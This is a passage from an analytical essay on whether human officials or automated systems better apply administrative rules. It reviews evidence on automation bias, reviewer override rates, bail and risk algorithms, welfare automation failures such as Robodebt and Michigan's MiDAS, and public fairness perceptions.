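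These results matter more for the taxpayer's excuse than for her filing date. Sympathy can influence an appeal that requires legal judgment, but it is unlikely to change a clerk's finding about the date. A clerk deciding whether appendicitis was a reasonable excuse might be swayed by his view of the taxpayer, and his notes might not show it.

### From the laboratory to the tax office

These experiments are useful because researchers can change one thing at a time. Spamann and Klöhn assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute a difference in verdicts to the defendant. In a real court, an unsympathetic defendant might also have a weaker case or a worse lawyer.

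These experiments cannot show how often working officials depart from a rule, because researchers deliberately choose cases in which the text and the purpose conflict. Most of the million late returns in Britain probably involve no such conflict. The participants were students, online volunteers, legal experts and judges. Unlike them, a tax clerk handles similar files every day, has a supervisor and perhaps a daily target, and knows that a real person will receive the notice. These pressures could make him apply the rule more literally or less so. The judges' task was the most realistic, since they had briefs, a statute and a trial judgment, but nobody would go to prison because of their answers.

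The coding experiments have similar limits. Students with two weeks and no experience of tax or traffic law will probably make errors that an experienced government team would catch, although Colorado's professionals also made many mistakes.

None of these experiments gave working officials and programmers the same manual and the same files. To test the question directly, researchers could take a thousand old tax returns, have clerks decide half and a program decide the other half, and then swap the halves. A panel of experienced lawyers could then judge the cases on which the clerks and the program disagreed. The clerks would need to be free to handle odd cases as they normally do, for example by ringing the taxpayer or asking a supervisor.

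## Evidence on how often human reviewers change a machine's decision

A tax authority that makes a clerk approve each automatic penalty presumably hopes the clerk will stop the wrong ones. Laws that treat a decision differently once a person has reviewed it also assume that reviewers catch mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people advice that contained deliberate mistakes, and by examining how often officials, judges and doctors depart from the output of systems already in use.

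Reviewers can make two opposite errors that affect the override rate, which is the share of machine outputs they change. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, lowers the rate. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgment, raises it. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the type of task and the level of automation help predict which will dominate.

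### Experiments with wrong or biased advice

Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The researchers showed them simulated suggestions, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

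The effects are large, but few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the numbers may not hold in practice. The experiment also had no group that received the same wrong suggestions from a colleague, so it is hard to tell whether the radiologists trusted machines too much or would have trusted any adviser who had been right ten times in a row.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by comparing how readily people follow an algorithm and a human expert. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from one or the other, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm. In a second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the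 prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. When the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor this effect of ethnic background. A scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had recently broken, which may have made the officials more careful.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger follow-up to this work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. One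 group worked alone, another had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more than the discriminatory one, even though the researchers had told them which they were using. They often ignored both, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

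The discriminatory AI still changed the results. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. People can therefore reject many of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias, depending on which ones they reject.

Many public systems estimate a risk and leave a person to act on the estimate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites experiments by Green and Chen that compared people's predictions of reoffending with and without an algorithmic risk score. Research by Green and others, summarised in Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), found that such advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people are usually wrong when they depart from it. It also found that people have used the scores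 in racially biased ways.

A risk score can influence people who never consciously defer to it. Someone deciding on bail must weigh the risk that a defendant will abscond against other considerations, and the score measures only the risk. Green reports that in simulated cases, seeing a score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight. A tax clerk whose screen displays "9 days late" in large red figures might think less about the appendicitis, though nobody has tested this.

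People may also review a machine's decisions less carefully when the machine is more accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters working with a low-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. He concludes that some teams may do best with a less accurate AI. A clerk reviewing a date check that is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 has very little reason to stay alert.

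### What a 3% override rate can mean

Suppose a program prepares 10,000 penalty notices and 300, or 3%, are wrong. An ideal reviewer would cancel those 300 and approve the rest. Someone who knew only the 97% approval rate might accuse the reviewer of rubber-stamping.

In the invented figures below, two offices each cancel 300 of the 10,000 notices. Clerks in Office A read the returns, while clerks in Office B cancel notices at random to look busy.

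| | Notice was wrong | Notice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Office A cancelled it | 240 | 60 |
| Office A approved it | 60 | 9,640 |
| Office B cancelled it | 9 | 291 |
| Office B approved it | 291 | 9,409 |

Both offices have an override rate of 3%. Office A ends up with 120 mistakes: 60 wrong notices its clerks missed and 60 correct ones they cancelled. Office B ends up with 582 mistakes, nearly twice as many as if its clerks had approved every notice unread. If all mistakes are equally serious, review reduces their number only when more than half of the reviewers' changes are correct.

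Green notes that guidance from EU privacy regulators and the ICO suggests that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An authority worried about this could tell its clerks to cancel more notices, which would raise its override rate and might make it more like Office B.

Filling in such a table requires knowing which notices were wrong. An authority could slip a few notices with known errors into the clerks' work, or ask experienced staff to decide a random sample again without seeing the first result. Either method would work well for dates, but it is harder to check decisions when people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a tool for selecting job candidates. Its supplier may use a statistical measure of fairness, while the reviewer has to apply EU discrimination law, which relies more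 on context and judges' intuition. If there is no stable correct result, it is hard to prove that the machine influenced the reviewer too much. An audit of clerks who decide what counts as a reasonable excuse would have the same problem.

### Bail judges and a child-abuse hotline

Researchers have rarely estimated whether overrides were right, but they have done so for American bail judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city where an algorithm advises judges whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime.

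The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge had kept some of those 80 in jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate it from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

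On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, though they overrode it about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court administrator therefore could not have identified these judges by their override rates.

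The skilled judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

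Judges did better in a randomised trial published by Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, which *Man and machine* describes as the first field trial of its kind. The judges followed the risk recommendations about 70% of the time. The recommendations did not significantly improve their decisions about cash bail, but following the algorithm alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made. Whether overrides help may therefore depend on the local algorithm and judges, so a legislature cannot assume that they will or that they won't.

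People can sometimes recognise a machine's mistakes as they happen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* concerns staff who answered a child-abuse hotline and decided which reports to investigate. Because of a software fault, some of the risk scores they saw were wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and could notice when the score did not fit it.

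### Records from Poland, Spain and Catalonia

Few administrative records are as informative as the bail data. Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles from 2014 to 2019, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020). A clerk asked the person questions and entered the answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 fixed answers. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the program placed 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. It also reports that the profile determined what help a person could apply for.

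The rules made it difficult for clerks to change someone's profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, add that unemployed people had no right of appeal and that the tool shut many of them out of employment programmes. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that collected statistics from 100 labour offices, recommended creating a right of appeal. If clerks rarely changed profiles under these rules, that would be weak evidence that they agreed with the profiles. A clerk who disliked the likely result could also have chosen another of the 22 answers, and the records would not have shown an override.

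In Spain, police officers question women who report violence by a partner and enter the answers into a system called VioGén, which rates the risk of further violence from none to extreme. The police use the rating to decide how much protection to offer. Officers can raise it by hand, but the usual figure is that they leave it unchanged 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces that figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure, as do officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint from The New York Times. All three reports may rely on a single old measurement.

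According to an elDiario.es article in the AI Incident Database, the Spanish interior ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on only 31 interviews, while the police had carried out more than five million risk assessments. The small sample is a fair objection to general conclusions drawn from the interviews, but not to the 95% figure if it came from the earlier study.

The ministry's own figures give some idea of how often officers might have needed to intervene. About 8% of women scored "negligible" and 14% of those scored "low" later reported further harm, while officers raised the score in about 5% of cases. A low score means that violence is unlikely, so some women in that group will be attacked even if every score is accurate. Officers may also have had no information that the software lacked. The figures therefore do not show that officers missed most of the errors.

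Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. In those 55 cases the software rated the danger too low and the officer did not recognise it either, though the figures cannot show how many a more attentive officer would have caught. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025.

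Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, an algorithm that estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Staff make the final decisions and can disagree with the algorithm, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their assessment seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Eticas' *RisCanvi* cites an official study of 410 prisoners given temporary release in 2010. It found that 42.7% of those RisCanvi had rated a medium or high risk for violence did not reoffend while they were out.

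Everyone in the sample had been released, so staff had let these prisoners out despite their scores, perhaps because they knew something reassuring about them. The finding therefore may not mean that staff often accepted false alarms. The sample also leaves out the prisoners whom staff kept inside, so it can't be used to check whether the algorithm was wrong about them.

Newer audits have not settled the matter. Euronews (2024) reports that the audit firm Dribia, which had access to official data from 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. However, the algorithm had failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who committed violence in prison were likely to reoffend. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no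 valid risk assessment at the time, because staff had not done one or it had expired. An override rate excludes these prisoners because there was no current output to change. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to flag claims for tests or treatments that the company did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. The software is close to a fixed-rule program. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the investigative news organisation ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

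Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica reporting quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. That speed is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than an override rate would be. Nobody can calculate an override rate from the published figures, because it is unclear how many of the claims in the system Cigna paid and how many it sent to doctors for denial.

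Patients sued Cigna, arguing that it had promised them individual review by a doctor. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports their claim that about 80% of appealed denials were overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that rate can't be applied to all denials. If, hypothetically, 5% of patients appealed, successful appeals would account for only 4% of denials, and the error rate among the other 95% would be unknown. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits rested on a misunderstanding. A California judge later gave the company a partial win in one of them.

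Cigna's doctors may have worked in a similar way without the software. A later ProPublica report, republished by the American doctors' group PNHP, covered doctors who reviewed denials recommended by nurses. Three former medical directors said a monthly dashboard, which let more than 70 doctors compare their output, made it clear that Cigna valued speed. Cigna replied that it does not let its doctors rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations and expects thorough, independent reviews. If the former directors are right, a law restricting only the software would have left patients with much the same problem.

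### Time, blame and the duty to give reasons

Overworked reviewers have less chance to find mistakes. A summary of the VioGén audit in the AI Incident Database says that officers raised scores even less often when they felt overworked. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on software.

An office can also discourage overrides by requiring reasons only from staff who disagree with the machine. Suppose a clerk has 200 notices to review in a day. Approving one takes 15 seconds, while cancelling one takes ten minutes because he must explain why in writing. If 3% of the notices are wrong, he needs an hour to cancel those six and less than 50 minutes to approve the rest. He could save almost an hour by approving everything, and his supervisor would probably never find out.

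Blame can have the same effect. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's results fit the idea that recommendations reduce the blame judges face for mistakes. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime, but a judge who ignored a warning has no such excuse.

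Offices may still have reason to limit overrides. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study might have done better if they had needed to justify each one. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requires its child-abuse hotline staff to explain overrides and get a supervisor's approval, and they still corrected many errors. An office could make the burden more equal by also asking reviewers for reasons in a random sample of the machine decisions they approve. It could also have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's, which Green reports has helped in experiments. The tax clerk would read the return and record whether he saw an excuse before the program told him that a penalty was due.

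### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give governments a false sense of security about faulty systems. He says governments should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

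Green adds that a reviewer gives the people in charge someone to blame. Police arrested a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An ideal reviewer would have rejected 96 out of every 100 matches, and Green thinks the police should never have given anyone the job of reviewing its matches.

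Regulators have accepted some of this criticism. TechDispatch (2025), a paper on human oversight that Spain's data protection authority has posted on its website, rejects the assumption that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. It also questions whether people and machines always work better together.

The evidence is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. The hotline staff, a tenth of the bail judges and the judges in the randomised trial all seem to have added something useful, which is good evidence against the claim that reviewers are useless. But it doesn't undermine Green's main demand, which is that an authority justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human review works, and obtain public approval. Without testing, an authority cannot know whether its own reviewers resemble the best judges or the other 90%.

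Others would give oversight to more than one person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the example of a hiring system that transcribes and evaluates interviews, and may make more transcription errors for some applicants than for others. The person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation and judge the applicant independently. Other staff watch the system as a whole and can switch the evaluation off, while compliance staff can also propose ways to make it fairer. This partly answers Green's complaint about blame, because someone other than the front-line reviewer can deal with the fault.

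Green responds to such proposals by arguing that even perfect reviewers would make an unjust system easier to defend. This is a serious concern with facial recognition, where critics object to the surveillance itself. The objection is weaker for the £100 penalty, because an unjust penalty would be no fairer if clerks did all the work.

Most of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, which are especially hard to review because people must spot bad forecasts by a system that was adopted for forecasting better than they do. A clerk reviewing the date check doesn't have to forecast anything, and Green says that where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, too much human involvement could make the results worse.

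## Field comparisons of officials and machines enforcing the same rule

A speed limit, like a filing deadline, leaves an official little to decide, and both police officers and cameras enforce it. Traffic records can therefore show how officials use their freedom to bend a simple rule. Records from welfare agencies concern more complicated rules and show what can happen when an agency removes officials from the process.

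### Reduced speeds on Florida tickets

In Florida, a ticket for driving 10 miles per hour over the limit costs about $75 more than a ticket for 9 over. Highway patrol officers usually know a driver's speed from radar before they stop the car, but they choose what speed to write on the ticket. In *A Few Bad Apples?*, the economists Goncalves and Mello (2021) studied how officers made this choice from 2005 to 2015. Their summary for Econofact, *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), reports that more than 30% of tickets were for exactly 9 over, while less than 1% were for 8 or 10 over.

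Economists call a pile-up like this "bunching". Real speeds vary smoothly, so a patrol that catches many drivers at 9 over should catch similar numbers at 8 and 10. The pile-up must come mainly from some officers writing down 9 for people who had gone faster. If drivers were causing it by holding their speed just below the threshold for the higher fine, it would appear in every officer's tickets, but about a third of the officers wrote fewer than 1% of their tickets at 9 over.

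The records do not include the speed on the radar, so the researchers used strict officers' tickets to estimate how fast drivers were going. Suppose a strict officer and a lenient one patrol the same road at similar times, and each tickets 100 drivers. The strict officer writes one ticket at 9 over the limit, and the lenient officer writes 41. If they stopped similar drivers, the lenient officer reduced the speed on about 40 tickets. The researchers cannot tell which 40, but they can do the same subtraction separately for white and minority drivers.

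This method fails if lenient officers stop different kinds of driver than strict ones do. Goncalves and Mello (2018), in an earlier version of the study, found that a driver's characteristics did not predict whether the officer was lenient, once they allowed for place and time. Strict officers also wrote just as many tickets as lenient ones. However, the data leave out drivers who received only a warning, so the study misses some of the officers' leniency and any bias in who received it.

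Officers discounted white drivers' tickets more often, writing about 34% of them for 9 mph over the limit, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. Minority drivers had been going about one mile per hour faster on average, which was too little to explain the gap. Goncalves and Mello estimate that 42% of officers discriminated, so dismissing a few of the worst would change little. The strictest officers also tended to work in counties with many minority drivers. When the researchers simulated moving lenient officers to those counties, the gap almost disappeared.

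The strict third of officers behaved much like a fixed-rule program, because they wrote down what the radar showed. If every officer did the same, the unequal discounts would end, but minority drivers would lose their discounts too. At $75 a ticket, white drivers would pay roughly $2,550 more per 100 tickets and minority drivers $1,875 more. Someone who objects mainly to discrimination should welcome the change, while someone who thinks the higher fine is too harsh might prefer to give everyone the discount.

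### Cameras and police stops in Chicago

The Florida study examined only human officers, though they behaved like machines. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) compared actual speed cameras with the police in Chicago. They used mobile phone location data to estimate the racial mix of drivers on each road, then compared it with the racial mix of drivers who received camera tickets and of those the police stopped.

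On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of camera tickets but made up about 70% of police stops, according to the researchers' article on ArcaMax. Rutgers Bloustein School's *Black Chicago drivers more likely to be stopped by police* reports that on roads where half the drivers were white, white drivers received just under 50% of camera tickets but made up less than 20% of police stops.

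The police and camera figures are not fully comparable, because the cameras recorded only speeding, whereas officers also stop drivers for other moving violations. UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains that the researchers took race from police reports for the stops but had to estimate it for the camera tickets. They also compared both groups with everyone on the road, not just those who broke the law. The camera tickets partly deal with this last problem, because if Black drivers had sped far more often than others, the cameras should have caught far more of them. Speeding alone is therefore unlikely to explain the police figures, though other violations might explain some of the difference.

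A city can also enforce a rule unequally by where it puts its cameras. If it put most of them in Black neighbourhoods, Black residents would get more tickets even though each camera treated every passing car alike. Comparing drivers on the same road cannot reveal this bias.

The Florida evidence is stronger on how officers treat people they have already stopped, and the Chicago evidence covers whom they stop. Together they suggest that officials bring both mercy and bias to enforcing a simple rule. In Florida, officers discriminated through their choice of whom to let off lightly. Anyone who argues for keeping officials because they can be merciful therefore has to consider who receives the mercy.

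### Indiana's welfare offices

Welfare claimants often need an official's help as well as a decision. In 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernise how people applied for and renewed benefits. Families had previously dealt with a local caseworker who knew their case and guided them through the forms. Under the new system they applied online or through a call centre, and their files became tasks in a computerised queue. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM. The state still made the final eligibility decisions.

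The change reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties in three waves, in October 2007 and in March and May 2008. The state stopped the rollout in January 2009 because the system was performing badly. Because the other 33 counties had kept their caseworkers, *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) could estimate the effect of the change from the records of nearly 3 million recipients.

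Wu and Meyer compared the change in enrolment in the automated counties with the change elsewhere over the same months. If enrolment fell by 5% in the automated counties and rose by 10% in the others, for example, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 15%. This assumes that enrolment would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups. It had done so for many years beforehand, and unemployment moved similarly in both groups during the recession that began soon after the rollout. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which had kept their caseworkers, because these were too unlike the rest.

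One year after automation, enrolment was lower than the comparison predicted by 24% in TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children, by 15% in SNAP and by 4% in Medicaid. In some counties, the number of people on a programme still rose because of the recession. Medicaid enrolment remained 2% lower in the automated counties four years after the system had ended.

The people who dropped out were often those who most needed help. People leaving SNAP in the automated counties had incomes over the three years to 2007 that were 7.9% lower than the comparison predicts, and their disability rate was 5.1% higher. Among applicants, by contrast, those who got onto SNAP were poorer than before, which suggests that the new process mostly put off people who were somewhat better off. Some of those put off may not have been entitled to benefits, since the share of SNAP cases that were overpaid fell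 sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country.

Wu and Meyer attribute the fall in enrolment largely to the loss of personal help, a lower tolerance for mistakes, and delays and faults at overwhelmed call centres. They do not estimate how much each contributed. Because these changes happened together, comparing counties cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of losing caseworkers.

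Among people in the study who received all three benefits before the change, TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% over three years and SNAP enrolment by 4.2%, while Medicaid enrolment barely changed. They dealt with the same system for each benefit, but had to renew TANF every six months and Medicaid only once a year. The drop in enrolment therefore seems to have depended on how often people had to prove that they qualified. A caseworker's help would have mattered at each renewal, but so would a lost document or a strict view of mistakes.

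The timing of the recovery suggests that bad management also contributed to the harm. SNAP enrolment began to recover in 2009, when the state made IBM correct its performance, before it ended the contract and moved decisions back to local offices. A better-run call centre might have avoided part of the harm without bringing back the caseworkers. To test this directly, some counties would need to introduce the software while keeping their caseworkers.

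In its later lawsuit against IBM, the state described a woman with terminal cancer who missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital. She rang the call centre to explain, but lost her benefits anyway. Her case resembles that of the taxpayer with appendicitis, except that she did get through to the office. Callers spoke to a different operator every time, and many operators had little training. Wu and Meyer also cite evidence that staff with a backlog sometimes recommended refusing applications early to make their work look more timely. Indiana still employed plenty of people after automation, but families no longer had one who knew them and could sort out a problem.

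### Robodebt in Australia

The royal commission on Robodebt examined a scheme that used a bad rule and also removed the officials who had limited the rule's effects. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held only a total from each employer for a longer period. The Department of Human Services divided this total evenly across the fortnights and treated each share as the person's actual income for that fortnight, a method called income averaging.

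Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She reports everything correctly. If her employer lists the A$26,000 as pay for the whole year, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. She then appears to have hidden A$1,000 from DHS in every fortnight she was out of work, and DHS may claim she must repay part of her benefits.

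DHS had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, and had sometimes used averaging. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the commission's account of how the new scheme differed.

| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 files a year | 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years |
| Averaging | In limited cases, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic unless DHS accepted other information |
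| Checks | An officer examined the file and could ask the employer | Mostly online, with as little staff involvement as possible |
| Burden of proof | DHS had to find out whether there was a debt | The recipient had to show that there was none |
| Period | One year at a time | Several past years |

The averaging rule was wrong whether a person or a machine applied it. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that in September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said averaged tax data could not "without more" support a conclusion that someone had been overpaid. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the commission, explains that the method assumes steady earnings throughout the year. That is often false for students and people without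 regular full-time jobs. A clerk who divided the same annual income by 26 would have produced the same false debt. Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, also lists a "Manual Intervention Process" among the early versions of the scheme, so the problem predates the online system.

Automation greatly increased the number of people the rule could harm. The 866,857 cases amount to about 289,000 per financial year, more than 14 times as many as officers had reviewed. According to the commission, a pilot's results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. At that rate, officers applying the new rule to 20,000 files a year would have raised about 12,000 doubtful debts, while the program would have raised about 173,000 from 289,000 files. On these rough figures, automation accounts for the additional 161,000. The old process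 would probably have produced far fewer than 12,000, because officers looked for better evidence before using an average.

Those checks were the slow and expensive part of the work, and the predicted savings depended on removing them. Recipients now had to find evidence themselves of what they had earned as long as five years earlier. For some periods, their letters gave no contact number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. By late 2016 the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. Unlike the tax office in *Pintarich*, DHS did not disown the letters its computers had sent.

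Officials tried to warn the government. In January 2017 a long-serving welfare worker told a journalist that colleagues had predicted incorrect debts. Less than 15 minutes after hearing of this, the responsible minister had dictated a reply that did not address the incorrect debts. The worker also reported that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. Clerks can report a bad rule, which is one of the better reasons for employing them, and here they did, but the people in charge did not act on the warnings. The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019 (dates from Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion.

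### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake about averages and also accused claimants of fraud. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for discrepancies in claimants' records. The system sent a questionnaire to anyone it flagged, then decided whether they had committed fraud by applying fixed rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan calls "logic trees".

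One of its rules spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked in January and truthfully reported no income in March could appear to have lied. Another rule found fraud if the person did not answer the questionnaire within ten days, although fraud requires intent and a missed message cannot prove it. According to the claimants' allegations in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the agency sent these questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped using.

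The best-known error rate comes from a state review published in December 2016. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), reviewers examined 22,427 automated fraud findings and rejected 20,965 of them, or 93%. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports a lower rate for the complete review, in which the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone.

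The same review covered another 22,589 cases, in which an investigator became involved after the computer flagged the claimant. The agency reversed 44% of these findings. Investigators therefore seem to have prevented many false accusations, though the agency did not assign cases to them at random and may have sent them the clearer ones. Even so, a 44% error rate is far too high for an office that accuses people of fraud.

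Much of the investigators' failure came from averaging wages. The agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 investigator cases it had reviewed, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) traces 72% of those reversals to averaged wages. Averaging therefore led to a mistaken finding in about 34% of the cases reviewed, and all other causes did so in about 13%. Most of the harm in this group came from a bad rule that people had applied or accepted. The agency published no such breakdown for the computer's own findings.

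Other harms came from the automation. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* suggest that a fault in importing data often left MiDAS without some of the information it needed. An investigator could have called the claimant, as staff have done since August 2015, when the agency stopped using the computer to decide these cases. State law, not the automation, set the penalty at up to four times the disputed benefits (Associated Press, 2017), so a wrongly accused claimant would have owed as much if a clerk had made the finding.

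The courts have mostly asked whether people had a fair chance to respond. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let claimants sue agency officials for allegedly cutting off benefits and seizing tax refunds without adequate notice or a prior hearing. It relied on older cases about ordinary welfare offices. In a later ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the court said it had decided that the computer's role "did not alter the inquiry".

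The state can also be liable. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven judges held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. Grant Bauserman had objected on time to a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund before it considered his evidence. Three months later it admitted that he had been entitled to the benefits and had misled nobody. The dissenting judges argued that the courts should not create a right to damages that the legislature had not provided.

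The federal case ended less well for the claimants. After years of litigation, only four claimants and two agency supervisors remained in that part of the case, and the evidence showed that the four had received notices and at least 30 days to object before losing any money. The Sixth Circuit ruled that the supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly forbidden such a procedure. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. The claimants had a right to notice and a chance to be heard, which an office staffed entirely by clerks would also have owed them. None of these rulings gave them a right to have a person make the original finding.

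## Surveys of how people judge decisions by humans and machines

People who think the law should guarantee a human decision often argue that the public finds machine decisions less fair. Researchers usually test this with vignette experiments, in which all participants read about the same decision but are randomly told that either a person or a computer made it.

### Simple tasks and tasks that need judgment

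Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, asked 228 Americans in 2016 about decisions at work. Each person read about one of four decisions, made by either a manager or an algorithm, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7. In a pilot, 21 other people expected algorithms to be slightly better at assigning maintenance checks and scheduling shifts, and managers to be better at hiring and evaluating staff.

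| Decision | Manager | Algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance checks in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 | 0.31 |
| Calling in café staff at short notice | 3.96 | 3.61 | 0.35 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 1.58 |
| Evaluating staff from recorded calls | 6.11 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

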